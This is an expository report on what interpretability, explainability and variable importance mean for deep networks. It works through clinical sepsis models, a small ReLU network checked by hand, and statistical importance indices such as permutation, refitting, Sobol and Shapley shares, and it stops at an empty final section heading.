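# Interpretability, explainability and variable importance in deep networks

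## A network, its inputs and its parameters

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. People use such networks to score patients, label images and write text. A person learns very little from reading the constants, so researchers in computer science and statistics have developed methods for describing what a trained network does and how its inputs relate to its output. These methods are for answering different questions, but people often apply them to the same network as if the question were the same.

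In this report, interpretability means knowing why a specific input yields a specific output. Explainability means dividing an output, or the credit for it, among the network's inputs or parameters. Variable importance, a term from statistics, means how much a variable matters for predicting an outcome across a population. This report's definitions of interpretability and explainability are a choice, because many authors swap the two terms or treat them as synonyms.

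### One patient's score

*Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network built from the records of 163,050 hospital admissions in Denmark. Its inputs are 33 measurements (27 laboratory results and six vital signs), averaged for each hour of a day. Its output is the probability, 76.2% for one patient, that the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

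A doctor might ask why this patient got 76.2%. A full answer would trace how the measurements led to the score, in enough detail to say what the score would have been with different measurements. The doctor might instead ask which measurements account for the 76.2%, and by how much. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares the predicted risk to a debt, to which each recorded feature contributes some points. For the Danish patient, Lauritsen and colleagues ranked fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin (a blood protein) as the top contributors. Or the doctor might ask which measurements predict sepsis among patients in general. That question is about patients and could be answered without this network.

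It is easy to shift from one of these to another without noticing. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) informally introduces interpretability as the question of why a network made a certain prediction, but the software it describes computes a score for each input.

The answers can differ even on ordinary data. In *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) used a random forest (a large collection of decision trees, not a network) to predict heart disease from 13 features of 270 patients. The model gave one patient a 66% risk. When they divided that prediction among the features, the share for the patient's type of chest pain was negative, meaning that it lowered the predicted risk. Yet across the test patients, chest pain was one of the three most important features, measured by how much the predictions worsened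 when each feature's values were shuffled between patients. A feature can be important overall because it raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others, as it did for this one.

Even with the network fixed and only individual predictions at issue, different requests bring back different measurements. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, trained a network on 284,302 admissions to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, from 55 inputs. They then explained its predictions in three ways:

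- An attribution gives each measurement a score for its share in the prediction. In their printed example, the concentration of oxygen that staff were giving the patient gets a very high score.
- A counterfactual is a changed version of the patient whose risk falls below a cutoff. The example changes heart rate, breathing rate, systolic blood pressure and oxygen.
- A rule is a set of conditions that make it likely that the risk stays above the cutoff, whatever else changes. The example has conditions on lactate, oxygen, breathing rate and heart rate.

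Blood pressure appears only in the counterfactual, and lactate appears only in the rule. Neither list is wrong, because the changes that would lower a score need not involve the same measurements as the conditions that keep it high.

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) put a network into use in two emergency departments in San Diego, where an alert shows the nurse the model's "top reasons". A nurse could read those as reasons to think the patient is becoming septic, or as reasons why the score is high. Earlier work had found that only 20.1% of positive predictions were correct at the alert threshold they chose. If that figure holds in use, then in about four alerts in five the listed items can accurately explain the score but can't be reasons why the patient is developing sepsis, because the patient isn't developing it.

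### The network as a function

We write the network as $f(x; \theta)$, where $x$ stands for the input variables, such as a patient's measurements, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, which are all the network's adjustable constants. After training, $\theta$ stays fixed and only $x$ changes from patient to patient.

The building block is a unit, or artificial neuron. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, shifts the sum by another constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice for that last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

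$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The units between the input and the final output are called hidden units, and a network with many layers is called deep. Without ReLUs or similar functions, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

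Even a network that is small by current standards can have thousands of parameters. Wright and colleagues count 11,301 in a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output. The first hidden layer has 10 × 100 weights and 100 biases, the second has 100 × 100 weights and 100 biases, and the output has 100 weights and one bias.

A much smaller one is enough to show most of the difficulties, and a reader can check it by hand:

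$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$$

The network has two inputs, two hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$, six weights and no biases. The weights into $h_1$ are 1 and 1, the weights into $h_2$ are 1 and −2, and the output is $2h_1 - h_2$.

Computing the output from the input, layer by layer, is the forward pass. Take the input (3, 1), meaning $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$:

1. The weighted sum into $h_1$ is 3 + 1 = 4. This is positive, so the ReLU leaves it alone and $h_1 = 4$.
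2. The weighted sum into $h_2$ is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. This is positive too, so $h_2 = 1$.
3. The output is 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7.

At the input (1, 1), the sum into $h_1$ is 2, but the sum into $h_2$ is 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is therefore 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, and $h_2$ contributes nothing to it. At (0, 0), both hidden units and the output are zero.

Lauritsen and colleagues built their sepsis network from the same parts, ReLUs and weighted sums without biases, and added a last step that turns the result into a probability. The toy is therefore less artificial than it looks. We know its entire mechanism, but we can still disagree about how much of the 7 to attribute to $x_1$ and how much to $x_2$.

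### Training, the gradient and held-out loss

Training is the search for good values of $\theta$. It uses a loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome. A common loss is the squared error. If the true outcome for the input (3, 1) were 6, the toy network's prediction of 7 would have a loss of (7 − 6)² = 1. The training loss is the average loss over the training data.

To reduce the loss, the computer uses the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved by a tiny amount and everything else stayed fixed. For example, the weight of 2 multiplies $h_1$, which is 4, so raising this weight slightly raises the output by four times as much. The slope of the loss is 2 × (7 − 6) × 4 = 8. The slope is positive, so the weight should go down. A step of 0.01 times the slope takes it from 2 to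 1.92. The output becomes 1.92 × 4 − 1 = 6.68, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.46. Real training adjusts all the parameters at once, uses a small random batch of examples for each step (200 in the sepsis network), and repeats this many times. The toy network keeps its original weights from here on.

The same calculus also gives slopes with respect to the inputs. As Koenen and Wright point out, several methods for explaining networks use the derivatives of the output with respect to the input variables, whereas training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. The word "gradient" covers both, which often causes confusion. Training adjusts the weights while keeping the patient's data fixed, whereas an explanation keeps the weights fixed and considers how the score would differ for a slightly different patient. Both kinds of slope describe only small changes. In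 the toy network, the slopes jump when $h_2$ switches off, which happens as soon as $x_2$ reaches half of $x_1$.

A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will perform well on new data, because a flexible model can come close to memorizing its examples. The usual remedy is to keep some data out of training and compute the loss on those data, which is called the held-out loss. Lauritsen and colleagues trained on 80% of their data, used 10% to monitor the training and tested on the remaining 10%, then repeated this with different portions. They also kept all of one patient's data in a single portion, since otherwise the network could have been tested on patients whose data it had trained on.

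The held-out loss estimates the expected loss, $E[\ell(Y, f(X))]$, which is the average loss over the whole population from which the data came. Here $X$ is the input of a randomly drawn member of the population, $Y$ is that member's outcome and $\ell$ is the loss. With little data, the estimate can be poor. When Wright and colleagues tested tuned models on separate slices of the heart data, accuracy was 67% on one slice and 100% on another. Many measures of variable importance are differences between two held-out losses, so this noise affects them too.

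### Local and global scores

A local score concerns one input, such as one patient, while a global score concerns the model or the population as a whole. Koenen and Wright illustrate the difference with a linear model, in which the prediction is a constant plus the sum of each variable times its coefficient. The coefficient is global because it is the same for every patient, whereas the coefficient times a patient's value for that variable is local.

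Suppose a model scores patients as $3a + b$. For a patient with $a = 0$ and $b = 4$, the score is 4, and all of it comes from $b$, even though $a$ has the larger coefficient. Which variable matters more across patients depends on how much $a$ and $b$ vary from one patient to the next, which the formula doesn't include. If every patient had $a = 0$, the coefficient of 3 wouldn't affect any score.

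A network with ReLUs has no single coefficient for each variable, because different hidden units are active for different inputs. A common way to get a global score is to average local scores over many people, but the result depends on who is included. Lauritsen and colleagues averaged over the patients who had sepsis, which is a sensible way to see what drives high risk scores in sick patients. A measurement that mainly keeps healthy patients' risk scores low could easily rank near the bottom of such a list.

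### The model and the process behind the data

An average over the whole population would still describe the network rather than the data-generating process, which is the real-world distribution of inputs and outcomes, including whatever biology makes some patients septic. A network approximates one aspect of that process. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call a variable's importance extrinsic when it refers to a fitted prediction model and intrinsic when it refers to the population. In their simulations, the two agreed most closely when the fitted model suited the process that produced the data. There is no reason to expect them to agree when the model fits badly.

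*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model fitted to data on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years. The inputs were age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was deliberately left out. A method that assigns credit only to variables the model's formula uses gave BMI exactly zero, but a method that follows the correlations in the data gave it some credit, because BMI carries information about variables in the formula, such as waist circumference.

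Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change, and changing a variable that the bank's model doesn't use won't help. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug doesn't care about one particular model, and would want every gene that carries information to get credit. That seems right, and *Null importance* (2026) similarly concludes, more generally, that whether a feature is important depends on the question, the data-generating process and the algorithm.

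The toy network shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and positive in a population. Then $x_1 - 2x_2$ is always negative, $h_2$ is always zero, and the output is always $4x_1$. The model $g(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1$, which doesn't use $x_2$, gives the same prediction as $f$ for every member of the population. The two models therefore have the same held-out loss, and no amount of data from that population can distinguish them. At the input (3, 1), which no member of the population has, $f$ gives 7 and $g$ gives 12. Changing $x_2$ alone changes the output of $f$ but never that of $g$. In the population, $x_2$ predicts the outcome exactly as well as $x_1$ does, and adds nothing once $x_1$ is known.

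## What "interpretability" and "explainability" mean

Here, interpretability means knowing why a specific input yields a specific output, and explainability means dividing a network's output, or the credit for it, among its inputs or parameters. For example, the toy network $f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ gives 7 at the input (3, 1). One way to explain this output is to multiply each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. The slopes at this point are 1 and 4, so $x_1$ accounts for 3 of the 7 and $x_2$ for the other 4. Other methods give different scores. To interpret the output, we can describe how the network computes it. For positive inputs, the network doubles the sum of the inputs, which gives 8 here, and then subtracts the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds twice $x_2$, which is 1. When $x_1$ doesn't exceed twice $x_2$, it subtracts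 nothing.

Authors' disagreement over these two words is partly about vocabulary and partly about what people should want from a network.

### What other authors mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. Lipton sorts these into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else a person can learn from a trained model. The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The toy network passes that test. Post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps that highlight the pixels with the most influence on an output, may reveal nothing about the mechanism. Lipton points out that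 people's explanations of their own decisions may have the same limitation, yet we still find them useful.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. This definition depends on what "explain" means, and they concede that explanation is itself hard to define formally. The tests they propose are more useful than the definition. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say how the input would need to change to produce a different one. Someone who knows why the toy network gives 7 at (3, 1) should do well at both.

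*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes interpretation from explanation. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as the class "handwritten 3", to something a person can look at, such as an image constructed to produce the strongest possible response for that class. An explanation is the collection of input features that contributed to a decision about one example, shown, for instance, as a heatmap over the pixels of a photograph that the network labeled "boat". Both definitions deliberately leave out the model's inner workings, because the aim is to characterize its behavior from outside.

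Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable when its form is restricted so that a person can follow it. She uses "explanation" for what is usually a separate model, built afterwards to imitate a black box. Her example of an interpretable model is a list of three rules that uses age, sex and the number of past offenses to predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 factors.

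Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful imitation would make the original model unnecessary. An imitation can also reproduce the model's predictions using different variables. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data sets she discusses, so an imitation that uses race could match a black box that doesn't. She prefers to call these imitations "summaries of predictions". Her argument about imitation applies less directly to attribution, since nobody offers a list of scores for one patient as a replacement for the model. *Interpretability versus Explainability*, by Namatēvs, Sudars and Dobrājs, makes a similar distinction but puts both imitation and attribution under explainability.

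### The same words the other way round

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, follows Rudin's usage and remarks that authors often write "interpretability" for what he calls explainability, but not the reverse. Shimizu, Izbicki and de Carvalho (2022) do the reverse in *Model interpretation using improved local regression with variable importance*. They define explainability as how well a user can understand a model's internal mechanisms, and interpretability as how well the user can understand the model's decisions without needing to understand those mechanisms. Their "interpretability method" fits a simple linear model around one case and reports an attribution for each variable, calculated as its coefficient times its value.

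The US standards body NIST also puts mechanisms under explainability. Its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output" in the context of the system's purpose. The framework links explainability to "how" a decision was made in the system, and interpretability to "why" the system made it and "its meaning or context to the user".

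That last phrase gives "why" an unusual sense. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a NIST report that the framework cites, illustrates it with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. By this standard, a doctor who knows that a sepsis risk of 76.2% means "examine this patient now" has the interpretation, even with no idea why the network gave 76.2% and not 30%. The sense of "interpretability" adopted here is therefore closer to NIST's "explainability" than to its "interpretability". NIST's usage has also varied. When it announced its draft principles for explainable AI, it presented explainability as the ability to answer the question "Why did you do that?"

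### Definitions from mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the internal steps a network uses to compute its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies internal mechanisms in relation to behavior. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that the result should be an algorithm that humans can understand. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes interpretability more narrowly as the subfield that tries to make AI "legible", meaning that people can understand how a system represents concepts internally.

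These definitions lack a criterion for success. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) provides one by defining understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must concern the network itself, not the software around it. It must refer to things that exist in the network, trace the causal steps from input to output without gaps, and be falsifiable. They also require the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's intermediate values, in addition to matching its final output.

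The toy network shows what this last requirement adds. For positive inputs, its output is $x_1 + 4x_2$ when $x_1$ is more than twice $x_2$, and $2x_1 + 2x_2$ otherwise. This two-case description always gives the right output, but it doesn't include the value of the hidden unit $h_1$, which is 4 at (3, 1). The omission matters when someone changes the network instead of the input. If they force $h_2$ to zero, the output at (3, 1) becomes 8, which nobody could predict from the two cases.

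It is unclear whether a network has only one correct description of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation is unique, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the internal features researchers extract aren't the only way to decompose a network's activity. Both could be right if current methods only partly recover the ideal explanation.

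The words "how" and "why" don't help much here either. Sharkey and colleagues associate the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" with attribution methods, and "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" with mechanistic work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the slogan "explaining why by explaining how" from philosophers of science, so for them a mechanistic account is an answer to "why". A reader who meets any of these words in a paper has to check what the authors apply them to:

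| Usage | A score for each input of one patient | An account of the network's internal steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted here | explainability | interpretability, if it shows why this input gave this output |
| Lipton | post-hoc explanation | transparency |
| Montavon and colleagues | explanation | neither |
| Rudin | explanation | interpretability, if the model is simple enough to follow directly |
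| Shimizu and colleagues | interpretability | explainability |
| NIST | unclear | explainability |
| Sharkey and colleagues | attribution | mechanistic interpretability |

### Four hard cases

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 coefficients, one for each input. If everyone accepts zero as the baseline, the explainability question has an exact answer, because each input's share is its coefficient times its value. People disagree more about whether anyone can know why the model gave its output. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) counts a high-dimensional linear model as interpretable, provided that the inputs themselves are. Lipton disagrees, because no person could work through a large enough model in a reasonable time. At ten seconds per multiplication, one prediction from this model would take about 28 hours. Lipton adds that a compact neural network might be more transparent.

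But a person can tell what a change would do without redoing the whole calculation. If one input rises by 2, the output changes by twice that input's coefficient, whatever the other 9,999 inputs are. So a person can use the model to answer both questions, although the answer to "why" has more parts than anyone can keep in mind at once. That answer describes only the model. Lipton notes that the coefficient for vaccination in a model of flu risk could be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

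A lookup table lists every possible input next to its output. If the toy network's two inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, the table has 100 rows, and the row for (3, 1) contains a 7. The table doesn't divide the output among the inputs, so it doesn't answer the explainability question. It gives the right output for every changed input, but someone who reads off the 7 hasn't learned why it is 7, so knowing why takes more than correct predictions.

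Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account suggests that the table lacks compression. On their view, a person understands a set of observations when they have a shorter description that exploits regularities in the observations and lets the person reproduce them. They add that not every compression is enough, since a zip file may not help anyone understand its contents. One line of algebra replaces all 100 rows of the table. But if the model itself is a table of arbitrary entries, "that is the entry for this input" is a complete explanation, because there is nothing more to know about the model.

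A rule could always give all the credit to the first input. At (3, 1), it would give 7 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. For the sepsis patient, it would credit the whole 76.2% to whichever measurement came first in the data file. The scores add up to the output, which is the conservation property that Montavon and colleagues want from a method that passes credit backwards through a network. They also require the shares that each unit passes down to add up to the credit it received. A rule that always passes everything to the first unit in the layer below satisfies that too. Montavon and colleagues say that the shares should depend on what each unit contributed, but the conservation equations don't define a contribution.

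This rule answers the explainability question as defined here, because it divides the output among the inputs, but the answer is useless. The definition doesn't determine which division is right, so every serious attribution method has to add conditions. The rule doesn't answer the interpretability question. It gives $x_2$ a score of zero, although raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 raises the output from 7 to 10.

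The last case is a full list of the weights. With the list, the network's layout and a computer, anyone can calculate the output for any input. But the list is the same for every patient, so by itself it can't explain why one patient got 76.2% and another got 5%, and it doesn't divide either score among the measurements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it the central oddity of the field that researchers know everything about how a network is implemented and still don't understand it, because understanding concerns the algorithm that the weights carry out. For a large network, the list answers neither question, although a person could in principle derive both answers from it. The toy network is an exception only because its six weights are few enough for a reader to see the algorithm in them.

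### Why a list of scores can fall short

The case against treating attributions as answers to "why" goes like this:

1. To know why an input yields an output, a person must be able to say correctly how the output would differ under at least some changes to the input.
2. An attribution is a list of scores for one input, and two models can have the same scores at that input but respond differently when it changes.
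3. So a person who has only the list can't tell which response to expect.
4. So having the list isn't the same as knowing why.

Different models can have the same list of scores. The linear model $x_1 + 4x_2$ also gives 7 at (3, 1), and multiplying its inputs by its slopes again gives scores of 3 and 4. But at (3, 2) the linear model gives 11 and the toy network gives 10, and at (1, 1) they give 5 and 4. The outputs differ because $h_2$ can switch off in the toy network, which the scores don't show.

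The requirement about changed inputs is easier to dispute. People can know why a dropped glass broke without being able to predict the result of every other fall, so the premise only requires predicting the effects of some changes. In its favor, Sharkey and colleagues include prediction on arbitrary inputs in their definition of understanding, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation tests for something similar. The requirement also fits ordinary requests for explanations. In an analogy Leblanc quotes, a real estate agent says that the price of a house was determined from the roof and the backyard, but doesn't say how. The buyer knows where the agent looked but can't tell whether a new roof would raise the price. In Rudin's image recognition example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph, so they can't explain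 the choice of one label over the other.

Some critics also want an explanation to describe the mechanisms that compute the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) objects that feature-importance methods explain decisions only by sensitivity or importance. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) similarly contrasts finding which input features drive a prediction with finding how internal components transform them. The argument from changed inputs doesn't depend on this demand. The two-case description of the toy network meets that argument's requirement in full, even though it leaves out the hidden units.

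A list of scores need not support predictions, but it sometimes can. Someone who knows how the scores of 3 and 4 were computed can divide them by the inputs to recover the slopes, 1 and 4, and correctly predict that raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.2 will raise the output to 7.8. This method stops working once $x_2$ passes 1.5, and that limit can't be determined from the list. Theorems and experiments are needed to establish how well the scores from real methods predict the behavior of real networks.

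### "Why" depends on the purpose

A defender of attribution can reply that no answer to a "why" question is complete, and that a good answer serves the person asking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this even for mechanistic explanations. They think the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on whether they want to intervene crudely, guarantee the model's performance or satisfy their curiosity. They quote a saying that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that someone making a decision at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours. Broniatowski thinks designers should always ask for whom a system is explainable or interpretable. If a nurse wants to know which measurement to recheck first, a list of attributions with fast breathing at the top may be enough.

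This is right about purposes, but it helps less with attribution than it seems to. The nurse rechecks the breathing rate because she expects the score to fall if the reading was wrong, which is a prediction about a changed input. If the score wouldn't fall, the list is misleading. Her purpose determines which changes matter and how precise the answer has to be. Similarly, the scores of 3 and 4 are good enough for someone who cares about small changes near (3, 1), but not for someone who wants to know what happens when $x_1$ is halved. Extrapolating from the slopes gives 5.5, while the network gives 5.

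Some purposes may not involve changed inputs. Someone could want only to divide a network's output among its inputs by an agreed rule, as people split a bill. That person is asking the explainability question, and a list of scores is the right kind of answer.

### Definitions that a computer can evaluate

A computer can't calculate "knowing why" or "understandable terms" until someone defines them more precisely. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, criticizes most definitions of explanation for this lack of precision. One of her examples defines an explanation as an "interface" between humans and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. She objects that this doesn't specify what an interface is mathematically or how to obtain one.

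This vagueness causes practical problems. Unless researchers define the quantity a method should estimate, they cannot prove that the method estimates it correctly or build a test case in which the true explanation is known. They then judge explanations by their own expectations. For example, they accept an explanation of a cat-or-dog classifier if it highlights the animal, even though the network may be using something else in the picture, which the explanation should reveal.

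Ghidini proposes defining explanations as variable importance measures. In outline, a researcher picks a summary of the model's output, disturbs one variable by adding noise or shuffling its values, and takes the expected size of the change in that summary as the explanation. The researcher can then estimate this value with the usual statistical tools. Under standard conditions, an average over the data converges to the true value as the amount of data grows, and repeating the calculation on resampled data gives a confidence interval. An explanation is wrong if the estimate fails to converge or isn't close enough to the true value.

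Suppose the population consists of only two inputs, (3, 1) and (1, 1), for which the toy network gives 7 and 4. Swapping their values of $x_1$ changes each output by 3. Swapping their values of $x_2$ changes nothing, because both are 1. By this measure $x_2$ has no importance, although it received 4 of the 7 points at (3, 1). Both numbers are correct, because the output at (3, 1) depends on $x_2$, but $x_2$ does not distinguish the two inputs.

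The proposal gives a precise answer to a question about a population, but it doesn't explain one patient's score. Precision also doesn't show that a quantity is worth computing. For example, the rule that credits everything to the first input is well defined and has no sampling error. Ghidini accepts that statistics can't supply the purpose of an explanation, and that people may find statistical measures harder to understand than a heatmap.

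Her complaint does apply to interpretability as defined here. The most practical remedy is probably a test like the one Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, in which researchers count how often people correctly predict the effects of changes to the input. But this requires human subjects, which Ghidini hoped to avoid, and a person with a lookup table would get a perfect score.

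## What statisticians measure when they measure variable importance

Ghidini's proposal resembles measures of variable importance that statisticians have used for decades, although most of those measure importance to the outcome itself rather than to a network's output. These measures give different results even when we know the population exactly, so we can't determine which is right by collecting more data or building a better network.

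*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) quotes other statisticians' remark that "there is no ground truth for variable importance". It treats as separate the causal question of how a person's outcome would have changed if she had been five years younger.

### A relevant variable and a bystander

Suppose that $X_0$ and $X_1$ each follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and that their correlation is 0.6. The outcome is $Y = X_0$, with no noise. $X_1$ does not appear in the formula for $Y$, but it carries information about $Y$ because it tends to be high when $X_0$ is high. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) use nearly the same example in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* to criticize the Shapley value, a popular importance index.

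The best predictor, $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$, is the average outcome among members of the population with the same inputs. No function of the inputs has a lower expected squared error. We write $X_{-j}$ for all the variables except $X_j$, and $m_{-j}(X_{-j}) = E[Y \mid X_{-j}]$ for the best predictor without $X_j$. Here $m(X) = X_0$. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $0.6X_1$, which leaves an error with variance $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. A prediction's $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that it explains, which is 0.36 for this prediction.

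### The indices

The simplest index is the regression coefficient. In a linear model, $m(X) = \sum_j \beta_j X_j$, the coefficient $\beta_j$ is the amount the prediction rises when $X_j$ rises by one unit and the other variables stay fixed. Here the coefficients are 1 and 0. Statisticians often square them, because the sign doesn't matter for importance, and standardize the variables first, because otherwise a change from kilograms to grams would change the ranking. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* that coefficients measure importance accurately only if the true relationship is at least roughly linear. If the outcome were $X_0^2$, for example, the best-fitting line would give $X_0$ a coefficient of zero, even though $X_0$ would determine the outcome completely.

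Marginal association is about a variable on its own. How well could someone predict the outcome from this variable and nothing else?

$$R^2_{\{j\}} = \frac{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid X_j])}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

This is 1 for $X_0$ and 0.36 for $X_1$.

Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests. The question is how much worse the predictions get if the model receives somebody else's value of the variable:

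$$E[(Y - m(X'_j, X_{-j}))^2] - E[(Y - m(X))^2]$$

Here $X'_j$ is the value of $X_j$ for another randomly drawn member of the population. If we replace $X_0$, the error is the difference between two independent standard Gaussians, which has variance 2, so the loss is 2. Replacing $X_1$ changes nothing, because $m$ doesn't use it. The loss of 2 is worse than the loss of 1 we would get by always predicting the mean, because $m$ still uses the wrong value of $X_0$.

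Refitting removes the variable altogether. How much worse would the best possible predictions be if nobody had measured it?

$$E[(Y - m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2] - E[(Y - m(X))^2]$$

Without $X_0$, the best prediction is $0.6X_1$ and the loss rises from 0 to 0.64, but without $X_1$ the loss stays at 0. Dividing the increase in loss by the variance of $Y$, which is 1 here, gives the drop in $R^2$. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) extends this definition to other measures of predictive performance, including classification accuracy. Suppose we only want to predict whether $X_0$ is positive. The sign of $X_1$ gives the correct answer about 70% of the time, so removing $X_0$ would lower the best achievable accuracy by about 0.30.

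The total Sobol index comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. It answers the question of how much the best prediction still varies, on average, once we know everything except $X_j$:

$$\psi_j = E[\text{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})]$$

The prediction, $X_0$, has a variance of 0.64 given $X_1$ and zero given $X_0$, the same two numbers as for refitting.

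Finally, the Shapley share asks how much a variable adds to the explained variance on average, if we add the variables one at a time in a random order. Let $v(S)$ be the $R^2$ of the best predictor that uses only the variables in the set $S$, and let $d$ be the number of variables. The share of $X_j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni j} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \right]$$

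where the sum runs over all sets that don't contain $X_j$. With two variables there are only two orders. If $X_0$ comes first, it adds 1 and $X_1$ adds nothing. If $X_1$ comes first, it adds 0.36 and $X_0$ adds the remaining 0.64. The averages are 0.82 for $X_0$ and 0.18 for $X_1$. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, trace this way of dividing $R^2$ to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. The same formula can divide a single prediction among its inputs if $v$ is defined differently.

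| Index | What it compares | $X_0$ | $X_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression coefficient | predictions one unit apart, other variables fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal $R^2$ | this variable alone with no variables | 1 | 0.36 |
| Permutation | somebody else's value with the true value | 2 | 0 |
| Refitting | all the other variables with all variables | 0.64 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | predictions that differ only in this variable | 0.64 | 0 |
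| Shapley share | each set of variables with and without this one | 0.82 | 0.18 |

### Why the bystander sometimes gets credit

The bystander $X_1$ gets credit only from an index that includes a comparison in which $X_0$ is unknown. Marginal $R^2$ compares knowing $X_1$ with knowing nothing, and there $X_1$ helps. The Shapley share gives that comparison half the weight, so it is half of 0.36. Refitting and the total Sobol index measure only what $X_1$ adds once $X_0$ is known, which is nothing. The coefficient and the permutation index are zero because the best predictor doesn't use $X_1$, which is a slightly different reason.

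It would be a mistake to conclude that marginal $R^2$ is always the more generous index. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a case in which $X_0$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and $X_1$ is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither variable alone improves on guessing, so both have a marginal $R^2$ of zero. Together they determine the outcome. Removing either one raises the squared loss from 0 to 0.25, which is the whole variance of $Y$. (Suppressor variables, which remove noise from another variable, are a further case in which a variable is useless alone and useful in company.)

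In this coin example the two refitting drops add up to 200% of the variance, whereas in the Gaussian example they add up to 64%. Refitting gives each variable full credit for a combination that works only when all its variables are present, and gives no credit for what interchangeable variables share. Shapley shares always add up to the $R^2$ of the full set, which is 100% in both examples, and each coin variable gets half.

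### The population quantity and its estimate

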